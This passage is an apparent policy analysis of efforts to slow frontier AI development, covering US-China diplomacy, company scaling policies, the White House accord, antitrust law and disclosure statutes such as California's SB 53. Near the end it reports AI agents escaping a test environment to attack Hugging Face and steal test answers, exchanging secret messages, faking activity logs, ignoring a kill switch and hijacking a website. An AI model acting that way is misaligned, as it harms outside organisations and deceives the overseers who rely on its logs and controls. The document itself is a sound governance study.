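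Open-weight models create a problem even if China's government wants to cooperate, because nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it. If the present lag continued, a government that held back a dangerous closed model would have about four months before an open model with similar abilities appeared. Companies could use that time to fix software the model can attack, for instance. The White House's secret review framework reportedly exempts open-source models, so it would not lengthen the delay.

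The argument about China is strongest for people who fear a rival's use of AI more than the technology itself. If the main danger is that developers lose control of their systems, a larger American lead would offer no protection, because an American company could cause the disaster. Amodei fears both dangers, so he wants to slow development while restricting China's access to chips. But those restrictions make an agreement with China harder to reach.

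### Beijing's response

China's foreign ministry answered Amodei's essay two days after it appeared. Its spokesperson said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and that all parties should work together. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at containing China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society said Beijing might ask what cooperation would look like if Washington wants help with safety while it restricts China's computing power.

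Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had made a similar complaint in May. In their view, American chip policy follows a "binary logic" of keeping the United States dominant and preventing China from catching up, even when Washington allows some sales.

None of this proves that China would refuse to slow down. Days after the essay, Xi Jinping said in Washington that both countries should keep AI under human control, and the head of China's security ministry has called for faster work on a system to manage AI risks. MIRI, a research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, collects such statements as grounds for hope in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire, who formerly led American policy on AI and China, expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith and recommends narrow talks combined with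 strict export controls. A government can make statements about safety without giving up much, so they are weak evidence that it would accept a limit. But the United States has not offered to limit its own companies either, so neither view has been tested.

### The hotline, the UN panel and the Manchester Compact

After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the American and Chinese governments followed up their May agreement to talk about AI by announcing a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. They scheduled the next exchange for November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two governments used different names for the dialogue because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

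The US-China communication channel for AI incidents could help in an emergency. If an American company's agents broke into Chinese systems, as OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems last summer, Washington could explain that it was an accident before Beijing treated it as an attack. But the channel does not limit what either country builds. Arab News' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that weeks earlier he had asked American companies not to slow down.

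The dialogue might later affect the pace of AI development if the two governments used it to share information about their progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is easier to sustain when each side learns quickly that the other has sped up. Accident reports would reveal little about pace, and each government would also need a way to verify what the other shared.

The UN's scientific panel has even less direct influence. It assesses evidence for governments but cannot inspect companies or set limits. Its September warning that people might lose control of more capable systems was not binding. Washington, Beijing and the companies disagree partly about how large the danger is, and a shared assessment could narrow that disagreement. The panel would need good information to produce one, and the companies hold much of the relevant evidence.

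Britain's proposal is broader. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement there could reach nearly all frontier developers, which a G7 agreement could not.

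The proposed compact does not limit the speed of AI development. Its independent checks would be the most useful part for pacing, if they covered unreleased models and governments could see the results. But a large group with such different interests may settle for general principles. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. Britain could instead act alone, for instance by requiring developers to let its AI Security Institute test their models before selling them in the country. If it waits for the G20, the timing of its own rules will depend on how quickly the United States and China can agree.

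## Rules that companies write for themselves

So far, developers have set nearly every limit on the pace of frontier research. A company can write such a rule in a few weeks and apply it to models that no regulator has seen. But the managers who write the rule usually also decide whether it applies, and they can change it when it becomes expensive.

### Thresholds and promised safeguards

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first company safety policy of its kind, and other leading developers then wrote their own. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* explains how these policies work. The company tests a model for dangerous abilities, such as copying itself onto other computers or helping a novice make a biological weapon. The results determine the model's risk level, and the company promises not to release the model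 until the safeguards required at that level are in place.

Anthropic first used its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, after evaluators found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. The launch also showed how a company can change its own rules. In 2023 Anthropic had promised that, before training a level 3 model, it would define level 4, including tests to warn that a model was approaching it. When Opus 4 came out, the policy had general thresholds for level 4 but not the detailed warning tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Its main list of policy versions did not record the removal of the promise, although a linked comparison of the texts did.

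Anyone could therefore find the change, but Anthropic didn't need outside approval to make it. Obsolete could spot the broken promise only because the promise was specific enough to check, whereas a promise to define level 4 "in good time" would have been too vague.

Companies also judge for themselves whether they have crossed a threshold. They have a lot of discretion when the measurements vary as widely as METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration.

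### The pledge to pause

In its early policy, Anthropic also promised to halt the training of any model that crossed a set level of capability, unless it was sure the model was safe. Anthropic removed this promise in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new version lets the company choose among more flexible responses. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

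In its policy document, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic argues that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. The race models support only part of this argument. In Gan's main scenario, restraint by one company still makes a catastrophe less likely, though by much less than a common rule would. But Gan's model leaves out a leading company's influence on how others work, which Anthropic's argument depends on heavily.

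The new policy ties delay to Anthropic's lead over its rivals. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a hypothetical scenario on the forum LessWrong, quotes a clause that requires the company to "delay AI development and deployment as needed". Anthropic must wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it has used up its lead. In the scenario its lead is two months, so it would have to wait two months at most, and with no lead it would not have to wait at all. The clause therefore requires the least delay when the race is closest, which is also when companies are most tempted to neglect safety.

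Anthropic has said it expects to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably do the same, according to an article in the legal publication Lawfare. This is a forecast rather than a promise, and companies do not yet have a way to verify that others have slowed down or paused.

Supporters of voluntary policies argue that these policies spread from one company to another. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "race to the top". He writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. The spread of safety policies after 2023 fits this account. But companies can copy a competitor that weakens its policies just as easily as one that strengthens them, and Amodei admits that the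 strategy works best for the leading company, whose progress also speeds up the field.

### Holding back a finished model

Companies have held back finished models since at least 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 and released it in stages over the year. Amodei led the team that built it. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic with him, argued publicly for withholding it, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

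In April 2026 Anthropic gave only about forty companies access to Claude Mythos Preview. By its account, the model could uncover thousands of security flaws that nobody had yet fixed, and all the major browsers and operating systems had some of them. Anthropic itself assessed the danger, designed the restriction and chose who would get access. A hospital or small software firm that wanted to use the model to find its own security holes before attackers did had no public body to appeal to. On the day of the announcement, an unauthorised group got into the model by using a contractor's access, which shows that the security of a restricted release depends on the partners a company picks.

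Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outsiders could see that the model was not on general sale, but they cannot verify how much of its lead Anthropic gave up. A company's own researchers can still use a model while customer access is restricted, so the restriction delays release and adoption more than research.

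### The July statement and Amodei's plan

The summer's incidents led employees of several companies to act together. Their July statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government for the means to slow down but did not ask for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

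The signatures are not binding, and not everyone who signed necessarily wants to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google wrote that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but that a plan was better than a panicked reaction to a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, would prefer the laboratories to design the tools voluntarily before the government steps in.

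OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some training voluntarily. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In one of the incidents, Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions. The public learned of Anthropic's pause only around the start of September.

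In his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked AI progress, with government help where the law requires it.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and take the difficulty of verification seriously.

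Anthropic committed only to using the evaluators, the one step a company can take alone. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Without such evaluators, a company has no good way to prove that it is keeping a promise about pace.

Amodei also explained why he had not supported earlier calls for a pause. He wrote that models in 2023 were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from extra time. Current models show many of the faults that researchers need to study. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well.

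OpenAI writes in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that decisions about the pace of AI should go through democratic processes instead of being left to any one laboratory or interest group.

### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September is the broadest set of promises so far. Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed it. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its terms, under which each company should have four layers of control:

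1. Staff monitor models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and make sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on the findings.

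The accord covers training as well as release, so it applies to internal tests like the ones that went wrong in the summer. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. Two companies could both comply while one chose a much more lenient auditor. Outsiders could check whether a company has appointed an auditor and a board committee, but the auditor reports to the committee, not to the public.

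The accord also has no speed limit and no penalties. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but did not explain how it would work.

On the day the accord was signed, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If the report is right, OpenAI already had people who could see a problem but could not make executives act. An independent board committee might help if warnings reach it in time and its members are willing to overrule the chief executive. The accord leaves both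 conditions to the companies.

### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay pre-training its next frontier model. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* and IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* describe several smaller steps that Anthropic also announced.

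| Anthropic's step | Pace affected | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training starts in January at the earliest instead of November | Research | Very little, because both dates come from Anthropic |
| 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps develop stronger ones | Research | Nothing without access to internal records |
| Limited internal use of one model during testing | Research | Nothing without access to internal records |
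| Later general release of some advanced models | Release | Whether the models are on sale, but not when they were ready |
| Over 100 more employees move to safety and security work | Research | Little, unless Anthropic publishes staff figures |

Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted to protect its models' weights (their trained parameters) from theft and make the models behave more reliably. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei says Anthropic will wait longer if the work is not good enough by January, though Anthropic itself sets that standard.

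Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. It also found that Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had recently decided to delay pre-training by "more than a month". This earlier disclosure makes the November announcement look less generous, but it makes the delay more credible, because a company can face legal action for false statements in a prospectus.

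A six-week delay is a sacrifice by the industry's standards. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and under the numbers in Gan's model, the delay lowers a company's odds against each rival by about 10%. But six weeks is only about an eighth of a year, and one extra year was the low end of what Amodei thought would greatly reduce the risk. The company is also continuing smaller research projects, so it has not stopped improving its models.

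Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining a major index, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

The 14-day wait is the more unusual step because it applies directly to recursive self-improvement. Anthropic will use the time to examine each new frontier model before using it to make future models more capable. The wait would add at most 8% to a model generation that takes six months, or 15% if AI shortened a generation to three months. The delay should be smaller in practice because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Safety and security work is exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify. Some research serves safety and capability equally, as Anthropic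 acknowledges in its own accounts of its computing power, so the exemption could become a large loophole.

### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Companies could slow down together without any of them losing its lead, but doing so might break US law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat certain agreements between competitors, such as price fixing and limits on output, as illegal without examining their effects. Courts judge most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

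A court could see a pacing agreement as a limit on output, because the companies would be agreeing to improve their products more slowly than they would if they competed. A safety motive might not make the agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended as protecting public safety. The law firm Holland & Knight considers it much safer legally for companies to invest in safety research together while each sets its own timetable.

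Sharing safety information also carries fairly little antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could usually exchange technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that similar reasoning could cover vulnerabilities in AI models and defenses against misuse. Exchanges about capabilities, training investment or release dates are riskier. Yet in Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies find restraint easier when they can see each other's progress, so pacing may depend on information that competition lawyers tell companies to keep to themselves. Publishing that information, or giving it to an independent evaluator, would probably be safer than exchanging it privately.

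On 18 September, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four companies behind them. Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their argument that other leaders' public support for Amodei's essay helped create an illegal agreement that would make subscriptions less valuable. Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws': Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google face lawsuit* notes that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched new models four days after the suit, so the subscribers may struggle to show that they lost anything. But even a weak lawsuit can make company lawyers more cautious.

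Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, opposes the idea. In The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he gives his personal view that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. New rules would make it harder for other firms to enter the market, and the exemption would let existing firms stop competing with each other. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, made a similar complaint about large companies writing the rules while protected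 by a waiver.

Companies that privately agree to limit the pace of AI development could choose terms that suit them and call any rival that refused to join reckless. This is a serious objection to a private agreement, but a weaker one to a public limit. Large companies could still lobby for favourable terms, though smaller ones would have a chance to oppose those terms in public.

OpenAI does not think companies need an exemption to discuss safety. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a 2025 paper, describes concern inside laboratories that such cooperation could attract regulators' attention. Lehane's account suggests these fears do not prevent safety talks, though a joint limit on the speed of development would be a much bigger legal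 risk.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted official guidance. A company can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement, and the department responds in a business review letter. Such guidance does not bind private plaintiffs or the states, so the companies could still face lawsuits like the subscribers'.

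American competition law allows a company to hold back on its own, but companies that agree to hold back together risk violating it, even though joint restraint would hurt each of them less. Congress could remove this problem by setting a limit itself, because companies that obey a law do not need an agreement with each other.

### When self-regulation works

*Governance Without a State* (2010), by the political scientists Tanja Börzel and Thomas Risse, examines whether private rules can work where governments are weak. In countries with strong governments, companies cooperate partly because lawmakers might otherwise impose rules the companies like less. Börzel and Risse call this threat the "shadow of hierarchy". A weak government needs private rules most, but it cannot make the threat that gives companies a reason to follow them. Pressure from foreign governments, a company's concern for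 its reputation, or fear of disorder that would harm its business can sometimes substitute for that threat.

The American chemical industry wrote rules for itself after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. A few years after the leak, the industry's main trade association started Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. Its codes of practice covered matters such as pollution prevention and emergency planning, but members largely assessed themselves, and the association set no explicit penalties for those that fell short.

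*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, tested the programme using the toxic emissions that plants had reported to the federal government between 1987 and 1996. The industry as a whole became cleaner, but members did not improve faster than other chemical companies, and there was evidence that they improved more slowly. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, compared members' plants with statistically similar plants of non-members and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. One possible reason is that joining improved a company's reputation whether or not it changed anything. The association later made outside certification compulsory.

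The nuclear power industry had more success. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant. INPO sends teams that include staff from other operators to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades the plants and tells chief executives in private meetings how theirs compare. Poor grades can also raise a plant's insurance costs. Joseph Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that operators took INPO seriously because they knew another bad accident anywhere could ruin all of them.

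INPO also had a strong regulator behind it. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the problems there fixed. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board for changes, and top executives left. Rees's account fits Börzel and Risse's argument well. But federal rules became stricter in the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the industry's improvement INPO caused.

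The White House accord provides for more outside checking than Responsible Care had in its early years. Unlike INPO, it does not compare companies by a common standard or penalize them for poor results, and no American regulator can shut down a dangerous training run. INPO's members also had less to lose by helping each other, because most electricity companies then served separate regions. AI developers compete for the same customers, so each has a reason to get ahead even though an accident at one company could harm the others.

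The threat of law in Washington is weak. Trump wants companies to police themselves, though the next Congress may be less willing to let them. The EU applies some of the foreign pressure that Börzel and Risse describe, but mostly over models on its own market. Anthropic's November delay suggests that companies can also have other reasons for restraint. The company had disclosed the delay to investors before the Democrats won Congress, and it wanted to protect its models from theft, which serves its commercial interest. A company has much less reason to accept a long delay that mainly protects other people.

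Nobody can yet test AI developers' promises the way King and Lenox tested Responsible Care. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because a 1986 federal law required both to report their emissions every year. AI developers publish no comparable record of their training runs, delays and security failures.

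## Disclosure duties and what they reveal

California, New York and the European Union now require AI developers to report on their safety work, as the 1986 law required chemical plants to report their emissions. A report slows a company down only if the company includes what matters, someone who understands the subject reads it, and someone with power over the company acts on it.

### California's SB 53

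In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required yearly outside audits of leading developers and a way to shut down their models. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds this pattern across American states, where strict bills have failed and modest ones that match industry practice have become law.

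Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the idea behind SB 53. Companies have most of the expertise, so they choose how to manage the risks. They publish their evidence, and the government checks their claims.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties fall only on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Since January 2026 a large developer has had to:

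- publish a safety framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks and guards against them, and then follow it;
- publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments and the part outsiders played in them;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months;
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

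A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A large developer that breaks these rules or its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earns in about eight minutes. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law's fines do not apply to them.

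The duty to follow the framework makes a company's promises legally binding, but the company can still rewrite them as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It also chooses which promises go into the framework. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. California therefore probably could not have enforced the pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped two months later.

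SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

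The whistleblower protections in California's AI law cover only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces this narrow definition to late amendments.

### New York's RAISE Act and the European code

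New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version, which closely follows California's law, in March 2026. New York will give companies 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in its Department of Financial Services will be able to write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The 72 hours start when a company determines that an incident has occurred, according to Hochul's memo on the agreement, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A company that is slow to understand what its models did could therefore report an incident more than 72 hours after it happened without breaking the rule.

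The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. New York's general labour law already protects employees and contractors who report a substantial danger to public safety, so it covers more people than SB 53's special protection.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories must keep a standard form describing each model's design, training data and computing power. For their most powerful models, they must also write a safety framework and a report for the EU AI Office. In the report, the company must explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and what would change that judgment.

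| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main readers | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | The public and the new state office | The EU AI Office |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (under the AI Act) |

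Californians can read a company's safety report themselves, while Europeans mostly have to rely on the AI Office to read it. But a company can tell a regulator things it would never publish.

### The first year of SB 53

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had not put in place the extra safeguards its own framework required at that level to guard against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work alone for long periods, which it believed this one could not. But it called its own wording ambiguous and admitted it had no definitive test of that ability (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety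 law*). The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no public case under SB 53 has followed.

This episode shows how outsiders can use published promises. The Midas Project made a detailed accusation using only OpenAI's framework and the company's safety report for the model. But the group had no power to settle what the framework meant, and the only official who could take OpenAI to court over it stayed silent.

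A larger test of the disclosure rules came in July, when about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. Three weeks later, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the Mission Local news article *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

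SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

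The attack injured nobody, so only the fourth definition could have applied. During a test of hacking rather than deception, the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. A stricter official might have counted this behavior, but would also have had to show that it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

Lawmakers created much of this gap. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists late changes that narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. When Newsom signed the bill, Winshell (2025) had already pointed out in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that companies would not have to report hacking that caused no such harm. The EU code does require signatories to report serious cybersecurity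 breaches within five days, but they send these reports to the AI Office in confidence, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

Outsiders also do not know how many reports California has received. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymous totals every year, starting in January 2027. At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, Mission Local reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted this problem. The law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

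Attorney General Rob Bonta has since turned to older laws. He announced an investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued, alleging that the company had created a public nuisance and broken the state's Unfair Competition Law, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. His office says there were at least 80 incidents and that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about them. The complaint describes the company's answers as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports,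 and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

If Bonta is right, even a subpoena has not gotten the state the information it wants, and fines may not change that. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that developers may rationally ignore a disclosure duty if the truth would expose them to larger penalties under other laws. Its example is California's training data law, where the state can seek up to $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law, but an honest answer could invite a costly copyright suit. A company that admits to a safety incident takes a similar risk. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta is also asking the court to order changes at OpenAI and take any profits from the practices he objects to. Either would matter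 far more to the company than a fine.

No good measure yet shows whether the new duties have made companies more open. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers changed the questions and the set of companies. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, with most frontier developers in between. The 2025 edition came out in December, just before SB 53 took effect, so it can serve as a baseline. SB 53 may not raise the scores much, because companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and the effects of their models on users, and the law requires little disclosure about any of these.

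### What Anthropic had to tell investors

American securities law penalizes misleading statements more heavily than SB 53 does. A company that sells shares to the public must disclose every material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important. If its prospectus misstates or leaves out such a fact, investors who lose money can sue. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, unless they checked the facts carefully. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, and private citizens cannot sue over the rest.

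Securities law may have made Anthropic more candid. In August its public report on AI-accelerated research left out an estimate that was in the private version. On 10 November it announced in an amended prospectus for investors that it had met its threshold for such acceleration. But METR had published its own assessment only days earlier, so it is hard to say how much of this candour came from securities law.

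The prospectus had also revealed the delay to Anthropic's next training run weeks before the public announcement. SB 53 does not require a company to disclose when it starts training a model, but investors care about the date because a late model can mean lost sales.

Securities law, however, protects investors, so a danger to everyone else is material only if it could also cost the company money. The law also gives companies a reason to list every risk they can think of, because warned investors have a weaker case if they sue. An alarming passage in a prospectus is therefore poor evidence that the company expects the worst. A developer can also avoid most of these duties by staying private.

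### Models that stay inside the company

SB 53 requires a public report on a model only when the company makes it available to others. Before that, the company can use the model for its own research without telling the public that it exists. Three of the models METR used to estimate Anthropic's acceleration were in this position.

The state receives the summaries of risk from internal use but must keep them confidential, and the company can set a different reasonable schedule. Even three months is long enough for serious problems to develop inside a laboratory. OpenAI saw the first signs of trouble in May and its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so a summary written in late spring might have mentioned neither. The summary also covers only the assessments a company has made, so it cannot include a problem that nobody there has noticed. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency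 in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues more broadly that SB 53 provides "disclosure of intentions", while safety requires verified compliance.

The revenue threshold leaves another gap. A company with billions of dollars from investors and nothing on sale would not count as a large developer, even if it used all its chips to build AI that improves itself. It would not have to publish a safety framework or send the state anything about how it uses its models internally.

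None of these laws requires a company to report how fast its research is going or how much computing power that research uses. A regulator would need to know both to enforce a common rule like Gan's. There is also no agreed measure of recursive self-improvement. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, argues that a duty to monitor it cannot bind anyone until one exists. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 for a single company shows how much the result depends on the method. But a regulator could ask for simpler information now, such as how many chips a company uses for research and when it first gave a new model to its staff.

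In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and testing. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise confidential information. This requirement would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the new request might help the company keep its lead by hindering competitors. That objection is weaker if the new requirement, like most of SB 53, applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

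### Has publication ever changed a timetable?

No report under SB 53 is publicly known to have delayed a model. GPT-5.3-Codex stayed on sale after the Midas Project's complaint. OpenAI paused training after an agent bypassed several safeguards and did not respond to a "kill switch", according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Anthropic paused some training weeks before the public heard about it. Managers at both companies acted on what they already knew.

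Publication had a slower effect by letting people outside OpenAI respond to the attack. More than 1,200 AI workers, some of them at other companies, signed "Pacing the Frontier" a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and California opened its investigation in August. Amodei's essay and the White House accord followed in September. By the end of November, Anthropic had postponed a training run, though Amodei said no incident had prompted this.

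But OpenAI made that disclosure voluntarily, and companies do not volunteer everything. In another incident in May, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, and the public learned of it only when Reuters reported it in September. A legal duty to disclose matters most for incidents like this one, which the company might prefer to keep quiet.
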